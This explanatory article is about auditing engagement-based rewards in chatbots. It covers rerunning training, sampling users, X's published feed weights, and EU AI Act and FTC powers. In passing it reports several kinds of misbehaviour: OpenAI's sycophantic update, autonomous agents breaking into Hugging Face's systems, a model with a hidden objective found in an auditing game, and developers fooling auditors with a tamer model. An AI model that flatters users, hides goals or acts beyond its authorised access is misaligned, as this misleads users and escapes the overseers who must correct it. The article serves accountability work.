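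Comparing GG with HH couldn't isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, because OpenAI changed other things too. An inspector would need an otherwise identical training run with the weight on thumbs set to zero. Cursor, which has released several versions a day, may have no recent version from before the live signal, and old ones are useful only if somebody kept them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists intermediate checkpoints, reinforcement learning environments and records of release decisions among the things evaluators working inside a company should be able to see.

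A developer could also cheat by answering the inspector's prompts with a tamer model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) studied a related trick, in which the developer reports a model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive for catching this, while extra queries and computing power mattered more for measuring unfair treatment of groups. Both experiments used small classifiers, so they are only a rough guide to auditing a chatbot. The paper also cites an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, but a team limited to ordinary queries did not.

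### Collecting fresh reactions

The last check puts the question to the public again:

1. The inspector draws a random sample of users and asks for their consent.
2. Each person gets replies from a randomly chosen version, either with or without the live reward in its training.
3. The software records the same event as in training, with the same buttons and attribution window.
4. A week later, the inspector asks something that the reward left out, such as whether the advice turned out to be right.

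The fourth step is the most valuable because it can separate replies that people liked from replies that served them well. It also needs fewer people. Detecting the rise in Meta's rate of heart reactions from 0.100% to 0.128% would take about 230,000 replies from each version. If people instead saw two replies side by side and 56% preferred the reply from one version, about 550 comparisons would usually be enough.

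An inspector should sample users who let the company train on their data to reconstruct the reward, and all users to judge the model's effect on the public, because the two groups may behave differently. Suppose that 70% of Cursor's users have turned off Privacy Mode, which lets Cursor train on their actions, and that they accept a certain kind of suggestion 40% of the time, while everyone else accepts it 20% of the time. The reward would reflect the 40% rate, but the rate for all users would be 34%. People who agree to take part in a study may differ from both groups.

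The users may also have changed since training. Those who disliked the flattery may have left, and those who stayed may have come to expect it, so an inspector who restores the old version may see different reactions to it. If the inspector suspects that a model harms vulnerable people, testing it on them would be hard to justify.

### X's published engagement weights

Outsiders have already had a chance to read one company's engagement weights. In March 2023, Twitter (now X) published much of the code that chooses posts for its "For You" feed. A model predicted how likely a user was to react to a post in various ways, and the code added up the predictions:

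$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, P(\text{reaction } k)$$

Twitter's notes gave a weight of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, and a report had about −369, as *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* recalls. The weights determined how posts ranked in the feed, not how a language model learned, but they answer the same question about what the company valued. Take two posts with invented probabilities:

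| Reaction | Weight | Holiday photo | Angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 2% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Report | −369 | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| **Score** | | **0.16** | **0.32** |

The angry post scores twice as high, although it gets half as many likes and 50 times as many reports. Outsiders could therefore conclude that the published formula gave arguments far more weight than quiet approval. They couldn't tell how often real angry posts had such probabilities, because that depended on machine-learning models that Fortune (2023) described as undefined in the release. They also couldn't confirm that Twitter was still using those numbers a month later.

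X published new code on 20 January 2026, and Elon Musk promised to do so again every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that this time X left out the weights "for security reasons". The new system uses a language model similar to Grok to predict reactions, but X released neither that model nor information about its training data. Readers could still learn some rules from the release, such as the feed's exclusion of posts more than a day old. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the release gives a pretence of transparency but doesn't make auditing possible.

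Nature Asia (2026) summarises an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues that found effects that could not be seen in the code. They moved X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found that the algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets. The algorithm's effects on political attitudes lasted after people stopped using it, so turning a system off may not let anyone measure the public's original reactions.

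### What the EU can demand

Voluntary access can be much narrower than these checks require. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers investigated the incident for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they were limited to seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

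The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over general-purpose AI models, which include those behind ChatGPT and Meta AI:

| Provision | What it offers an inspector | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annex XI | Documentation of what the model is designed to optimise for | In force, with extra time for models released before August 2025 |
| Training-data template | A public statement on whether the model learned from user interactions | The same |
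| Articles 91 and 92 | Power to demand information and evaluate models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 12 and 19 | Logs from high-risk systems, kept for at least six months | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |

Annex XI comes closest to requiring providers to disclose a reward. Under the final text, reproduced by Better Regulation (2024), they must document their training methods, main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For the April update, OpenAI could truthfully have answered that it optimised for helpful, safe and accurate replies that users like, without revealing how much weight it gave to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Position* (2026), a paper on chatbots and well-being, suggests a more useful disclosure, in which providers state whether each mode is optimised for engagement, immediate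 satisfaction or longer-term outcomes.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers use the template for the public summary to state whether a model was trained on data from users' interactions with their products, including their AI models. A "yes" could mean that the model was trained to imitate good conversations, that a reward model was trained on users' heart reactions, or that each keypress was used as a reward. The answer might not cover user reactions that were used only to decide which version to release. The Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

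These duties began on 2 August 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic update. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

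Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and it can fine providers for misleading answers. Under Article 92, if the answers are insufficient or the Commission is investigating systemic risks, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and that providers of the most advanced models must address risks including harmful manipulation.

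Under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require a provider to stop logging the Commission's access, so that the company can't see what it tested. The list doesn't mention training data, user reactions or A/B results. Employee-level access might cover them, or the Commission could request them under Article 91, but it would have to show why it needed them. None of these provisions requires a chatbot's provider to keep its users' reactions. The logging duty covers high-risk systems in use, and data-protection law can require earlier deletion, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes.

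The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and that another went to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries. Neither set is known to have covered rewards from users. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information about recent safety incidents. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build its own capacity to check.

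### US orders and laws on engagement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can obtain company records without a special law on AI. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, what they do with users' messages and how they test for harm. The FTC used its power to study an industry, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

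CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law and was seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The reporting doesn't mention rewards. But the FTC can act against deceptive practices, so rewards could become relevant if, for instance, a company had promised users not to train on their reactions and then done so.

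Lawmakers have found it harder to restrict engagement itself. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children to take breaks. An earlier draft would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement. China's internet regulator proposed rules in December 2025 that would forbid providers of humanlike chatbots from making dependence a design goal and require them to get separate consent before training on users' conversations.

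A ban on a design goal is hard to enforce if a company pursues the goal only by choosing which version to release. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act partly avoids this problem by banning manipulative techniques that have "the objective or the effect" of seriously distorting people's behaviour and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An inspector could therefore rely on A/B results and new experiments without proving what the company intended. The inspector would still have to show manipulation and actual or likely significant harm, which a higher user return rate doesn't establish.
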